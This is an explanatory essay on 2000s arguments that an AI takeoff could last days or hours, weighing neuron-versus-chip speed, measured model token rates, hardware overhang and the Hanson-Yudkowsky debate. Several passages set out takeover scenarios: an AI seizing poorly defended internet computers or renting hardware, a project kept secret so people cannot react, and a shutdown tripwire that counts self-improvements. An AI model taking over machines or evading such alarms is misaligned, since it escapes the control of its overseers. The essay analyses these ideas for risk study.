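# Arguments in 2000s AI risk writing that AI takeoff would last days or hours

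## What was claimed, by whom, and what the clock was measuring

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In the late 1990s and the 2000s, a small group of writers expected this to take weeks, days or even hours. The most prolific was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American nonprofit. These writers had many reasons, including that transistors switch faster than neurons fire, that a program can copy itself, and that an AI that understood its own code could rewrite it.

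Speed mattered to these writers because it determined how much time people would have to correct a mistake. During a ten-year takeoff, engineers could find and repair faults and governments could pass laws, but an AI that took off in an afternoon would keep whatever goals it started with. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length plan for giving an AI benevolent goals, Yudkowsky (2001) therefore told designers to assume that the first version must have no unrecoverable errors.

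### Terms and people

Writers distinguish soft takeoffs from hard ones. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff*, a reference page from the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, defines a soft takeoff as one lasting years or decades and a hard takeoff as one lasting "minutes, days, or months". According to the page, a takeoff might be soft because the AI's learning method demands more than the hardware can provide, or because the AI has to learn from events in the outside world, which happen at their own pace. In texts from the 2000s, a hard takeoff usually means one lasting minutes to weeks, too fast for people to respond to. Yudkowsky and Hanson also called a hard takeoff "FOOM".

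The AI in these scenarios is generally a seed AI, which starts below human level and is designed to understand and improve its own design. Yudkowsky's favourite precedent was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It consisted of rules of thumb, some of which modified other rules. One of them changed "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". Eurisko never came near general intelligence. A successful seed AI would go through recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes it better at finding the next. For example, an AI that devised a better way of storing memories could install it and take on its next design problem with a better memory.

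The Singularity Institute began as a proposal in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999), which Yudkowsky kept revising through 2000. The plan called for a nonprofit to help bring about the "Singularity", a term he borrowed from earlier writers and used for the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought humanity was in a race with molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build objects atom by atom and can copy themselves. He considered this the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. The Institute was founded in July 2000 and was tiny. A year later, Yudkowsky was its only available expert on making AI safe, and he also expected to lead its programming once coding began. The Institute was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

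A loose circle of mailing lists and websites surrounded the Institute. Many were transhumanist, meaning that their members favoured using technology to enhance human beings. The most thorough argument about takeoff speed was between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects those posts and the comments the two exchanged beneath them.

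### The time claims in order

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the underlying idea in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but he did not estimate how long the explosion would last. The word "explosion" suggests seconds, but nothing in his argument implies that timescale.

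The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He added that all the human rules would be thrown away, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and that this would probably happen faster than any technical revolution so far. He reasoned by comparison with animals, which adapt about as fast as natural selection works. Humans can run through possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Vinge argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would leave humans behind as humans had left the animals.

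Vinge's "blink of an eye" is hard to turn into a number, because he was comparing the change to the rise of humankind, and a decade is also brief by that standard. He did ask what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event, but answered that he had only analogies to offer. The firm dates in the paper are for when takeoff starts. He would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Someone could accept that forecast and expect the takeoff itself to last an hour or a generation.

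Five years later, *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky 1998) took up the question of duration in response to the transhumanist philosopher Max More. More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he thought it doubtful that drastically superintelligent thinkers would follow immediately. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, and he strengthened it by adding that all humans operate at pretty much the same level of intelligence, which may be a coincidence but may also mark a barrier at which any mind tends to stop. He answered that an unconscious biological process wires people's brains, so the human plateau is weak evidence about a mind that can redesign itself.

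Yudkowsky still allowed for a halt. He wrote that a seed AI could stay at human-level ability "for years, through two or three additional doublings of power" if it reached that level on a single supercomputer, had no further computing power to expand into, and programmed no more efficiently than the people who made it. Two or three doublings would take three to four and a half years at the then commonly assumed rate of one every eighteen months. Yudkowsky set the upper limit at ten years. He expected, however, a bottleneck somewhere below human level and then "a sharp snap upwards" that would rapidly pass human level. He did not estimate how long the snap would take, and the ten-year limit applies only to the wait before it.

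Yudkowsky had grown more confident by the time of *The Plan to Singularity*. He now called a merely human-equivalent AI a "low-probability event", since an AI near human level ought to be able to redesign itself for greater efficiency, become more intelligent as a result, and repeat the process. He predicted "a fast transition" from AI considerably dumber than a human to intelligence considerably smarter, but again gave no figure for how long it would take. The closest he came was a budget item for renting better computers "for a few days and a couple of million bucks", which the Institute might do if its own proved too small for the decisive run. The plan also includes an estimate of "a couple of days", but that is for an already superintelligent AI to build nanotechnology.

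*Creating Friendly AI* gives explicit, short timescales for the increase in intelligence. Its glossary defines a hard takeoff as a transition from prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to strong transhumanity or superintelligence "over the course of days or hours". A table elsewhere in the book contrasts "weeks or hours to superintelligence" with a slow takeoff of "months or years to transhumanity".

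The table lists assumptions that are "conservative" in an engineer's sense, which Yudkowsky explained with a toll bridge. Someone forecasting the bridge's revenue should assume half the expected traffic, while someone designing its structure should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Likewise, a takeoff of weeks or hours was a case that a safe design must handle, whether or not it ever happened. The table's two durations also have different endpoints, since the slow takeoff ends at a transhuman mind and the fast one at a superintelligence. The book's glossary defines the first as substantially beyond human ability and the second as enormously beyond it. One suggestion that Yudkowsky passed on would put the first at three or four times human capacity and the second at a hundred or a thousand times. The contrast between the two durations therefore understates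 the difference in speed.

A few pages later, however, Yudkowsky wrote that he pictured "an ultrarapid takeoff" because he thought it "actually the most likely scenario", so caution alone does not explain the short figures. He did not say which of his figures, if any, he meant by "ultrarapid".

The best-known wording comes from Yudkowsky's post "Recursive Self-Improvement", dated 1 December 2008, which predicted a fast, local increase in capability. Fast meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and local meant that the increase would happen inside one AI or one project, leaving the rest of the world behind. Ten days later, in "What I Think, If Not Why", he loosened the claim. He wrote that the core argument did not require a speed of one week, and that a FOOM that took two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". He still thought a takeoff would look fast to human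 eyes if it happened at all, but his case that a single AI could leave everyone behind no longer depended on a takeoff lasting days or hours.

### Three intervals under one figure

These durations measure at least three different periods, and a short figure for one implies nothing about the length of the others.

The first stretch runs from human-level ability to superhuman thought and takes place inside computers. The 2001 glossary entry is about this stretch, though the period it describes can start below human level. The second stretch runs from superhuman thought to physical power, meaning the ability to make and move things without human help. Its length depends on laboratories, deliveries and chemistry as well as on thinking. The "couple of days" in the plan of 2000 refers to this second stretch.

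The third interval runs from the first sign of trouble to the end of human control, so its length depends on what people notice and when. In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed an alarm for a primitive self-improving program that makes about 1,000 small improvements to itself on an average day. A counter would page the programmers and shut the program down if it made 50,000 improvements within twenty-four hours. He advised checking the counter after every improvement because an hourly check might come too late, since "A lot can happen in an hour." He thought this threshold was low enough to give the programmers a pretty good chance of arriving the next morning before the program had advanced far enough to rewrite all its code.

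The third interval can be much shorter than the takeoff itself. When Yudkowsky allowed that a FOOM might last two years, Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. If the project stayed secret that long, people might have no time to act.

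In the same debate, a short figure for one interval was clearly applied to the whole takeoff. On 10 December 2008 Hanson restated his opponent's position as the claim that somebody might soon design a seed AI that "within roughly a week" would grow from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. Measuring capability as something like economic output, he estimated that the AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. That is about sixty doublings, or one every two hours and forty-eight minutes for a week. Hanson observed that hardly any AI researcher or growth economist would expect such a rate over such a range.

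Yudkowsky answered that twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right, unless Hanson meant "the tail end after the AI gets nanotechnology". He described three stages: "some number of years" to bring the AI up to a critical point, an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude from there to nanotechnology, and some more orders of magnitude afterwards. Hanson had read the week as including the years of ordinary development.

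Yudkowsky's own definition from nine days earlier is partly to blame. He had given FOOM a timescale of weeks or hours and described its result as an AI able to deliver decades' worth of technology in a short time, probably including molecular nanotechnology. His illustration was an AI that orders custom proteins over the internet, with a turnaround of seventy-two hours. An AI might conceivably work out what to order within hours, but it would then wait three days for the first delivery and another three for any second attempt. Because the definition put the timescale and the technology in the same sentence, readers had good reason to think that "weeks or hours" covered both the thinking and the building.

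### Disagreement at the time

Even people who took superhuman AI seriously never agreed on these figures. More had publicly expressed doubts by 1998. By 2008 Yudkowsky had noted that most people who objected to his scenario objected to the "fast" part. Hanson objected mainly to the "local" part. He thought that useful tools and minds need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community. He later compared the hope of redesigning a mind all at once to the hope of a grand theory of cities: "Minds, like cities, best improve gradually".

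Other well-known figures are harder to place on either side. According to LessWrong Wiki, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec preferred a soft takeoff to a hard one because it would be safer and easier to engineer. Vinge shared this preference, despite his talk of the blink of an eye. All three could have preferred a soft takeoff and still expected a hard one. The same page lists the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in print, among those who discussed whether a hard takeoff was feasible.

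### Two tests for a reason

Behind the figures stand the reasons, and two questions help in judging whether a given reason supports a takeoff of days or hours.

One question is whether the reason is independent, meaning its premises can be supported without assuming that the AI is already superhuman or already improving explosively. Suppose a man says he will be out of debt by the summer. If his reason is a new contract with a higher salary, his creditors can read the contract today. If his reason is that rich people have access to excellent investments, which will clear his debts, he may be right about rich people, but he has to become rich before the reason applies to him, and that was already in doubt.

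The other question is whether the reason supplies a rate, meaning how long each step takes. A sourdough starter that doubles ten times grows about a thousandfold, but this takes forty hours if each doubling takes four hours in a warm room, and ten weeks if each takes a week in the refrigerator. Similarly, ten rounds of self-improvement take ten hours if each round takes an hour, and five years if each takes six months. An argument that each round leads to the next is equally sound in both cases.

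Neither of the two founding texts passes both tests, though Good never offered his argument for this purpose. He starts with a machine that already far surpasses every human being, so his argument does not cover the transition from human-level to superhuman thought, and he gives no time for any step after it. Vinge likewise starts from a point at which "greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". He does give a ratio, but it compares human thought with natural selection, which he says is thousands of times slower. Deriving a day or a month from that ratio would require knowing how long a machine takes to design a better machine, and in 1993 nobody had seen a machine do it.

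## Electronic speed against neural speed

Vinge compared human thought with natural selection, while Yudkowsky compared neurons with processors, whose speeds can be measured in a laboratory. A neuron signals by firing, or sending a brief electrical pulse along its fibre, and must rest for a moment before firing again. Yudkowsky usually put the top rate at 100 to 200 firings a second. A processor carries out roughly one basic step per beat of its clock, a steady electrical signal. An ordinary processor of the 2000s ran at about two billion beats a second, or two gigahertz (GHz). If each beat could do the work of one neural firing, a mind on that processor would think about ten million times as fast as a person.

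Both numbers measure serial speed, the number of steps a system can carry out one after another in a second. Adding more hardware of the same kind does not raise it. Ten typists can copy ten letters in the time one typist needs to copy one, but they cannot speed up a correspondence in which each letter answers the previous one. A mind with a higher serial speed would finish a train of thought sooner even if the thinking could not be divided among helpers.

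### The 31-second year

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002), a paper on how to design a general AI, describes human thought as tuned to "massively parallel 200Hz biological neurons", meaning neurons that fire 200 times per second. The brain makes up for their slowness by having about a hundred billion of them, joined by a hundred trillion synapses. Computers of the time had few but very fast processors, which Yudkowsky called "massive serialism". He claimed only that this might let an AI run relatively simple thoughts faster than a person can.

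In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter drafted in 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the brain with the limits of physics rather than with existing processors. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. He concluded that physics allows a device the size of a brain to compute a million times as fast as a brain. A human mind running at that speed would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds.

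The biology is sound, though the usual figure of 200 firings a second is too low as a maximum. Macmillan's *Neural Communication*, a chapter of a psychology textbook, gives a range of up to 100 or even 1,000 firings a second, and Szymik's *Nervous Journey* gives the same 150 metres a second for nerve signals. Hewitt's *Ultrafast spikes carry supra-kilohertz signals in the cerebellum* (2014) reported that researchers keep finding faster neurons, some of which fire more than 1,500 times a second. A 2 GHz processor still cycles 1.3 million times as often as a neuron firing at 1,500 times a second, so disputing the neural figures does not refute the argument.

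The figure of 31 seconds is the length of a year, about 31.5 million seconds, divided by a million. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds. Subjective time is how long a human would need to do the thinking that a mind does.

| Speed-up over a person | Clock time for one subjective year | Subjective time in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 36.5 days | 10 days |
| 100 times | 3.7 days | 100 days |
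| 10,000 times | 53 minutes | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 31.5 seconds | 2,700 years |
| 10,000,000 times | 3.2 seconds | 27,000 years |

The bottom rows show why a takeoff of days did not seem too fast to Yudkowsky. In the 2006 chapter he imagined an AI that needs a week to obtain fast tools for acting on the world. People would find a week alarmingly short, but an AI thinking a million times faster than a human would have had more than 19,000 years to think. At ten or a hundred times human speed, it would have had only between ten weeks and two years, and the scenario is much less convincing. The argument therefore depends heavily on how fast a real AI would think.

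### The hundred-step rule

Yudkowsky brought the comparison into his debate with Hanson in a December 2008 post called "Hard Takeoff", which appears in their joint collection. He wrote that processors had a serial speed of 2 GHz while neurons fire 100 times a second "on a good day", a ratio of twenty million to one. Nobody yet knew how to use those processors for thinking. Once somebody did, he expected an abrupt change, after which the best thinking on Earth would run in "computer time".

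To support this he cited the hundred-step rule, which the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard set out in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982). A neuron needs a few milliseconds to take in signals and respond, and people can recognise a face or understand a word within a few hundred milliseconds. At five milliseconds a step, half a second allows a hundred steps, so the brain must recognise a face in about a hundred steps or fewer. AI programs of 1982 needed millions of steps for similar tasks.

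Feldman and Ballard concluded from the rule that if the brain recognises a face in only a hundred steps, billions of cells must do an enormous amount of work in parallel during each step. A 2 GHz processor completes a hundred clock cycles in 50 nanoseconds, ten million times faster than the half second a person takes. This appears to give the machine a large advantage, but the comparison leaves out how much work is done in each step.

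Suppose, as a rough approximation, that each of the brain's hundred trillion synapses passes on one signal a second, and that a processor needs one clock cycle to imitate each signal. A single 2 GHz processor would then need 50,000 seconds, or about fourteen hours, to reproduce one second of brain activity. Matching the speed of one brain would take 50,000 such processors sharing the work perfectly, and running a million times faster would take fifty billion. The ratio of ten million is therefore a ratio of thinking speeds only if the machine has vast parallel hardware or its program needs far less computation than the brain does.

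Yudkowsky thought that a well-designed, medium-sized computer cluster might do high-grade thinking much faster than a human, even with less total computing power than a brain. He suspected that the brain's parallelism is mostly "cache lookups", meaning that it retrieves stored answers instead of working them out each time. Similarly, somebody too slow at arithmetic to work out a bill while the customer waits could memorise thousands of bills in advance, but would need a huge memory to do what a calculator does without one. If the brain works this way, a fast processor could work out most answers afresh and would not need the storage.

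He presented this as a suspicion and gave no measurement to support it. The hundred-step rule cannot provide one, because a hundred rounds of lookups take the same time as a hundred rounds of heavy calculation.

Computer chess shows that a poor method can cancel the advantage of a fast clock. In 1997 a home computer already had a clock far faster than any neuron, but by one later account, chess programs on such machines could match the best human players only if they had vastly more time. The programs examined huge numbers of positions, whereas a grandmaster considered a few good ones. Not everyone accepts that extra time would have closed the gap, because strong players also used long thinking times better than the programs did.

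### What one step costs on a real chip

The AI systems of the 2020s allow a more direct test because their delays on real chips are known. A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce a token, it passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies them by large matrices of stored numbers. Each token depends on those before it, so the model normally has to finish one token before starting the next.

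In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), the AI researcher Ege Erdil added up the delays in a chip whose clock cycles each last about a billionth of a second. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 cycles, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. With other start-up delays, Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip, takes at least about 4.5 millionths of a second, or more than 6,000 cycles, to complete any matrix multiplication. A multiplication large enough to keep the whole chip busy takes at least 100 millionths of a second, or about 140,000 cycles.

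A typical model might have a hundred layers, with at least two such multiplications in each. The machine completes 10,000 multiplications a second in sequence, so two hundred take 20 milliseconds, or about 28 million clock cycles. The model therefore produces about fifty tokens a second. If one multiplication corresponds very roughly to one round of neural firing, the machine is fifty times faster than a 200-hertz neuron, rather than the millions of times faster that comparing clock speed with firing rate would suggest.

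Fetching data from memory takes up much of the time a model needs to produce text. A model's stored numbers do not fit in the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits of an ordinary AI chip, so the chip must fetch them again for every token. *How fast can an LLM go?*, an online explanation of these limits, describes hardware that can do about 4,000 trillion operations a second but can fetch only 6.7 trillion bytes a second. This hardware has to process about 295 tokens together before arithmetic, rather than fetching, limits its speed. It would need about a hundredth of a second to fetch all the numbers in a model with 70 billion of them, stored at one byte each. By this method, the model could write a single reply for one user at no more than about a hundred tokens a second, however fast the chip's clock runs.

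Operators serve many users at once, which raises total output but does not speed up any single train of thought. Steinhardt (2022) illustrates the difference in *How fast can we perform a forward pass* with a computer that produces a thousand tokens in parallel, each taking one second. The time per token is one second, not a thousandth of a second.

Erdil preferred to compare minds by the total number of operations they perform per second. By one common estimate, the brain performs the equivalent of a thousand trillion, about as many as an H100 chip. The brain uses 20 watts of power, while the chip uses 700. Erdil concluded that the models of early 2024 did not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense.

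His case against the clock comparison is convincing, but the total arithmetic he uses instead measures how much work gets done, not how soon one line of reasoning finishes. A takeoff within hours depends on both. The same figures lend some support to Yudkowsky's guess about the brain. Erdil estimated that one token takes 100 billion to a trillion operations, so the brain's estimated capacity would be enough for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, far more than anyone can speak or write. Either the brain uses most of its capacity for other things, or it can do more in a second than a language model can with thousands of tokens, or a machine can reach much the same result with less work.

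### Could faster chips recover the lost factor?

Several people who answered Erdil thought he had described one industry's practices rather than a limit on machines. One said he had been unfair to machines, since a single neural firing is not a thought either. That is true, but completed acts can be compared instead. A person takes about half a second to recognise something, and Erdil's model takes a fiftieth of a second to produce a token. The machine is therefore 25 times faster if the two acts are comparable, but it is doubtful that they are.

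Another reply proposed a machine with a separate multiplying circuit for every connection in the network, as the brain has a separate synapse for each, so that no stored numbers would need to be fetched from memory. For a network the size of GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion stored numbers, this would take about 310,000 times as many multiplying circuits as an H100 has. By this estimate, the machine would run one to two million times as fast as a brain, which would bring the speedup back to the figure in the 2006 chapter.

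Erdil objected that signals need time to cross so much hardware. A single chip with a thousand trillion multiplying circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and light can cross a kilometre only 300,000 times a second. Since the same reply had put the brain at about 1,000 steps a second, the chip would be only 300 times faster. His correspondent answered that engineers would divide the circuits among some 10,000 chips with optical links, so that each group handled one layer and no signal had to cross the whole machine at every step. The design seems possible in principle, but the correspondent doubted that anyone would build it, because the same chips earn more when many users share them at lower speed.

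Another argument compared heat output. A modern processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, 100,000 times as much as the brain, which gives off about a hundredth of a watt. On this view, anyone who learned to run the brain's essential computations in silicon could run them far faster by using far more power. A brain-sized block of such silicon would draw a megawatt. The comparison shows, as Yudkowsky said, that biology is nowhere near the physical limit. But the chips in Erdil's calculation were already running at high power, and they still needed 28 million clock cycles for each token.

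### Measured speeds

Chips have since far exceeded Erdil's fifty tokens a second. In May 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured how fast different hardware ran Llama 4 Maverick, a large model from Meta. Ordinary cloud services delivered between about 50 and 300 tokens a second to each user. Nvidia's newest chips, with special tuning, delivered 1,038. Cerebras chips, which are the size of a dinner plate and have memory spread among the arithmetic circuits, delivered 2,522. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small programming model that runs on Cerebras chips at more than 1,000 tokens a second.

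Counting a token as three quarters of an English word lets us compare these speeds with human ones. Adults read about four words a second, and a quick typist types about one.

| System | Tokens a second | Multiple of human reading | Multiple of quick typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's estimate for an ordinary chip, 2024 | 50 | 9 | 38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick on Nvidia chips, 2025 | 1,038 | 195 | 780 |
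| Llama 4 Maverick on Cerebras chips, 2025 | 2,522 | 470 | 1,900 |

So Erdil's explanation of why nobody offered much faster service was right for the chips he described, but a change of design removed much of the obstacle within about sixteen months. The gain was fiftyfold, far short of a millionfold. In *LLMs can be faster*, Gwern (2025) considered such demonstrations a useful correction for readers who judged machine speed by watching a chatbot slowly print its answer. He saw no natural law that would limit a human-level AI to human speed, and he thought the demonstrations give a feeling for "super-fast-intelligence rather than super-smart-intelligence".

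Comparing words per second exaggerates how much faster the models think than people do. People think faster than they type, and they consider many things that they never write down. The models often write thousands of tokens of working before they answer a hard question. More capable models can also take longer to produce each token. Erdil noted that this was true of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any non-trivial task. The model with the highest speeds in the table was not the most capable of its day.

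Speed on whole tasks is therefore a better guide, and it is lower. Participants in the discussion of Erdil's post put language models at ten to a hundred times human speed on tasks that both can do. One of them expected a future AI to run a start-up at that multiple too, apart from the time it spent waiting for other people. These figures are judgements, not measurements, but an example shows why whole tasks speed up less than writing does. Suppose a programming job takes a person three hours, and an AI does it by writing 100,000 tokens and running ten minutes of tests. At 50 tokens a second, the AI finishes in 43 minutes, about four times as fast as the person. At 2,500 tokens a second, it finishes in under eleven minutes, about seventeen times as fast. Writing fifty times faster makes the AI only about four times faster at the whole job, because the tests still take ten minutes.

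### The argument returns in 2025

Yudkowsky was still making the comparison in September 2025, when he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. It compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with unusually fast neurons that fire a hundred times a second. It argues that even if imitating one firing takes a thousand transistor operations, a machine could do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster. A subjective year would then take 53 minutes.

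Critics called the passage an egregious error because a thousand transistor operations come nowhere near the work of a neuron, which combines signals from about a thousand others. One multiplication uses thousands of transistors. Defenders replied that the allowance should be read as a thousand sequential clock cycles, with as many transistors as necessary working in each cycle. One multiplication takes around eight cycles, so a thousand cycles allow a good deal of complicated arithmetic. At least one critic found this persuasive and withdrew his objection.

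The two sides were largely answering different questions. The defenders were right about what could be built with unlimited parallel hardware and the critics about the hardware that exists, although the book says its figure holds even for an AI limited to modern hardware. In Erdil's example, each multiplication takes about 140,000 clock cycles, well over a hundred times the book's allowance. Specialised chips have narrowed the gap. A machine that produces 2,500 tokens a second, with 200 sequential multiplications per token and a one-gigahertz clock, spends about 2,000 cycles on each multiplication. If one multiplication did the work of one round of neural firing, the best hardware of 2025 would need only about twice the cycles the book allows. Nobody knows whether it does, and the answer matters far more to the comparison than transistor speed.

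### A rate for thinking

This argument passes the test of independence, one of the two tests for a reason. People can check its premises about nerves and circuits without assuming that any AI is superhuman or improving explosively. It does assume a program that thinks as well as a person, but a takeoff starts with such a program. The million-times figure is less well supported, because it requires hardware that nobody has built. If the AI has to design that hardware and have it manufactured, the speedup comes partway through the takeoff and cannot explain how the takeoff began.

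The argument from electronic speed also gives a rate, which is rare among arguments for a fast takeoff, but it is a rate of thinking, not of becoming more intelligent. If the step from human-level to far superhuman ability requires fifty years of thought by a single mind, it takes 26 minutes at a million times human speed and six months at a hundred times. If it requires fifty million years of thought, it takes fifty years even at a million times human speed. Estimating the length of a takeoff therefore also requires an estimate of how many subjective years of thought the step needs.

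In 1993, Vinge distinguished a mind that merely runs faster from one of a higher kind, and asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog would add up to any human insight. The example somewhat understates what speed could do, because a human-level AI, unlike a dog, could at least work on AI research. But it would still have to test its ideas on computers that had not sped up along with it. For a mind a million times faster than a person's, a program that runs for half a minute would take about one subjective year, and a test that runs for a week would take about 19,000.

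The Singularity Institute's summary, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010), mentioned that running AIs at high speed could amplify improvements, but called the rate of improvement "hard to estimate" because an AI might use up the easiest improvements first. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better a mind becomes when it uses its thinking to develop better minds or bigger or faster brains. Those returns cannot be determined by measuring neurons or transistors.

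## Computing power waiting for the right program

How much thinking an AI can do in a day depends on how many processors it has as well as how fast each one runs. Many writers of the 2000s expected the first human-level AI to have more processors available than it needed. Computers had been getting cheaper and faster for decades while AI research seemed stuck, so by the time someone wrote the right program, the world might already contain thousands of times more computing power than was required to run it.

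A hardware overhang is a surplus of computing power that already exists when somebody finds the right AI program, and that the program can use at once. If a country lays railway track for fifty years before anyone builds a working locomotive, the first train can reach any town within a day or two. If the locomotive comes first, trains can spread only as fast as crews lay track.

### Three situations under one name

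*Hardware overhang*, a reference page by the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, defines the term as a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AIs when the software for them is developed. In the opposite situation, the software is developed while the hardware is still expensive, so powerful AIs are rare at first.

Writers have also applied the idea to two other situations. In one, a running AI suddenly obtains much more hardware, for example by renting it. In the other, an AI that wastes most of its computing power becomes efficient, freeing hardware it already occupies.

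An AI could gain extra computing power in three ways, each of which requires something different to happen first. Spare hardware may already exist because the software took longer to develop. To acquire new hardware, the AI needs money or the ability to take over other people's machines. Freeing hardware the AI already has requires someone to make its program far more efficient. If the AI does this itself, the improvement is part of the takeoff the argument is meant to explain.

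Specialists disagree about what the term means. One AI researcher asked friends to define it and got several answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The researcher objected that this means little on its own, because a good enough method could produce human-level AI on very little hardware. The amount of spare hardware depends on how much the program needs, and no such program existed in the 2000s.

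### A thousand processors and fifty years

In his December 2008 post "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky imagined a fairly sophisticated AI running on a thousand processors. It is improving itself, but so slowly that just the changes it has already planned would take fifty years. The AI then either takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet, which Yudkowsky called "eating the Internet", or sells a service and uses the income to rent a huge number of computers. Either way it is no cleverer than before, but it might have 10,000 times as much computing power, the equivalent of ten million processors.

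The effect depends on how much extra computing power speeds up improvement. Yudkowsky compared Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with Kasparov himself. Programs like Deep Blue usually need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in playing strength. Human players seem to improve roughly in proportion to extra study, which Yudkowsky attributed to their grasp of the game's regularities. He guessed that for an AI somewhere in between, 10,000 times as much computing power might make self-improvement only ten times as fast.

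The planned changes would then take five years instead of fifty, but a takeoff that lasts years is still soft. The table shows how much the result depends on the conversion from computing power to speed. In the row for Yudkowsky's guess, speed grows with the fourth root of computing power, the simplest rule that fits his two numbers.

| How speed of improvement grows with computing power | Speed-up from 10,000 times the power | Fifty years becomes |
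|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 10,000 times | 44 hours |
| With the square root | 100 times | 6 months |
| With the fourth root (Yudkowsky's guess) | 10 times | 5 years |
| Each tenfold increase adds the starting speed again | 5 times | 10 years |

Only the top row gives a figure in hours or days, and that figure holds only if the research divides perfectly among ten million processors. If the speedup is the fourth root of the increase in computing power, finishing in a week would take about 46 trillion times the original amount.

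Yudkowsky argued against the bottom row. The human brain is three times as large as that of a typical primate of human size, and its prefrontal cortex is six times as large. Modest amounts of extra hardware were evidently useful enough for natural selection to favor them, even though the extra neurons were no faster than the old ones. He compared that growth, which took about five million years, with an AI that expands onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

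But he added the condition that the AI must be at least as good at writing software for its new hardware as natural selection was at adapting brains to their new size. Natural selection had millions of years to do this, and the five minutes cover only the delivery of the hardware. If the AI needed a year to learn to use ten million processors well, the takeoff would last at least a year.

### The uranium pile

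Yudkowsky argued that, besides producing the tenfold gain, extra hardware would make every later improvement worth more, because better code would run on 10,000 times as much hardware and would help the AI find further improvements.

He compared the AI to a pile of uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. In a small pile, so many neutrons escape that any chain of splittings soon dies out. Adding uranium does not change how the atoms behave, but each neutron passes more of them on its way out. Above a certain size, each splitting causes more than one further splitting on average, and the reaction grows.

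In a nuclear chain reaction, the number of atoms splitting grows only if each splitting causes more than one other on average. If a hundred splittings cause ninety more, and those cause eighty-one, only about 35 are left after ten rounds. If a hundred cause 110, and those cause 121, there are about 260 after ten rounds and 1.4 million after a hundred. A small change in conditions can therefore turn a fading reaction into an explosive one. If self-improvement works the same way, an AI could look stuck for years and then take off after gaining more computers, without any new insight.

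But crossing a threshold does not determine how fast the growth that follows will be. Uranium explodes quickly because each round of fission takes a tiny fraction of a second. In Yudkowsky's example, the first round of changes after the AI gains its new hardware takes five years. If each round doubled the speed at which the AI could complete another round of the same size, the rounds would take five years, two and a half years, fifteen months and so on. The sixteenth would take little more than an hour, but almost ten years would have passed by then. If each small change took effect as soon as the AI made it, rather than at the end of a round, the total would still be about seven years.

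The process can fit into days only if the extra hardware makes the AI far more than ten times faster, or if the AI is already improving quickly before it gets the hardware. Yudkowsky claimed only that extra hardware "could potentially" push an AI over the threshold. He said it would not do this for a stupid program, and he doubted that any mathematics could quantitatively predict the course of a hard takeoff.

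### A wasteful program becomes efficient

Ten years earlier, in *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky had placed the surplus computing power in the hardware the AI was already running on. He reasoned that, because nobody knew how the brain's wiring worked, a crude imitation might need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain and still be almost unconscious. It might take up a tenth of the internet of about 2018 and run at "glacial speeds".

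If this AI then learned to use hardware as efficiently as the brain does, it would need only 1% of its computing power to maintain its old level of intelligence and could use the other 99% to think better. Yudkowsky expected that by the time it had used that up, it would probably have become more efficient again and freed still more.

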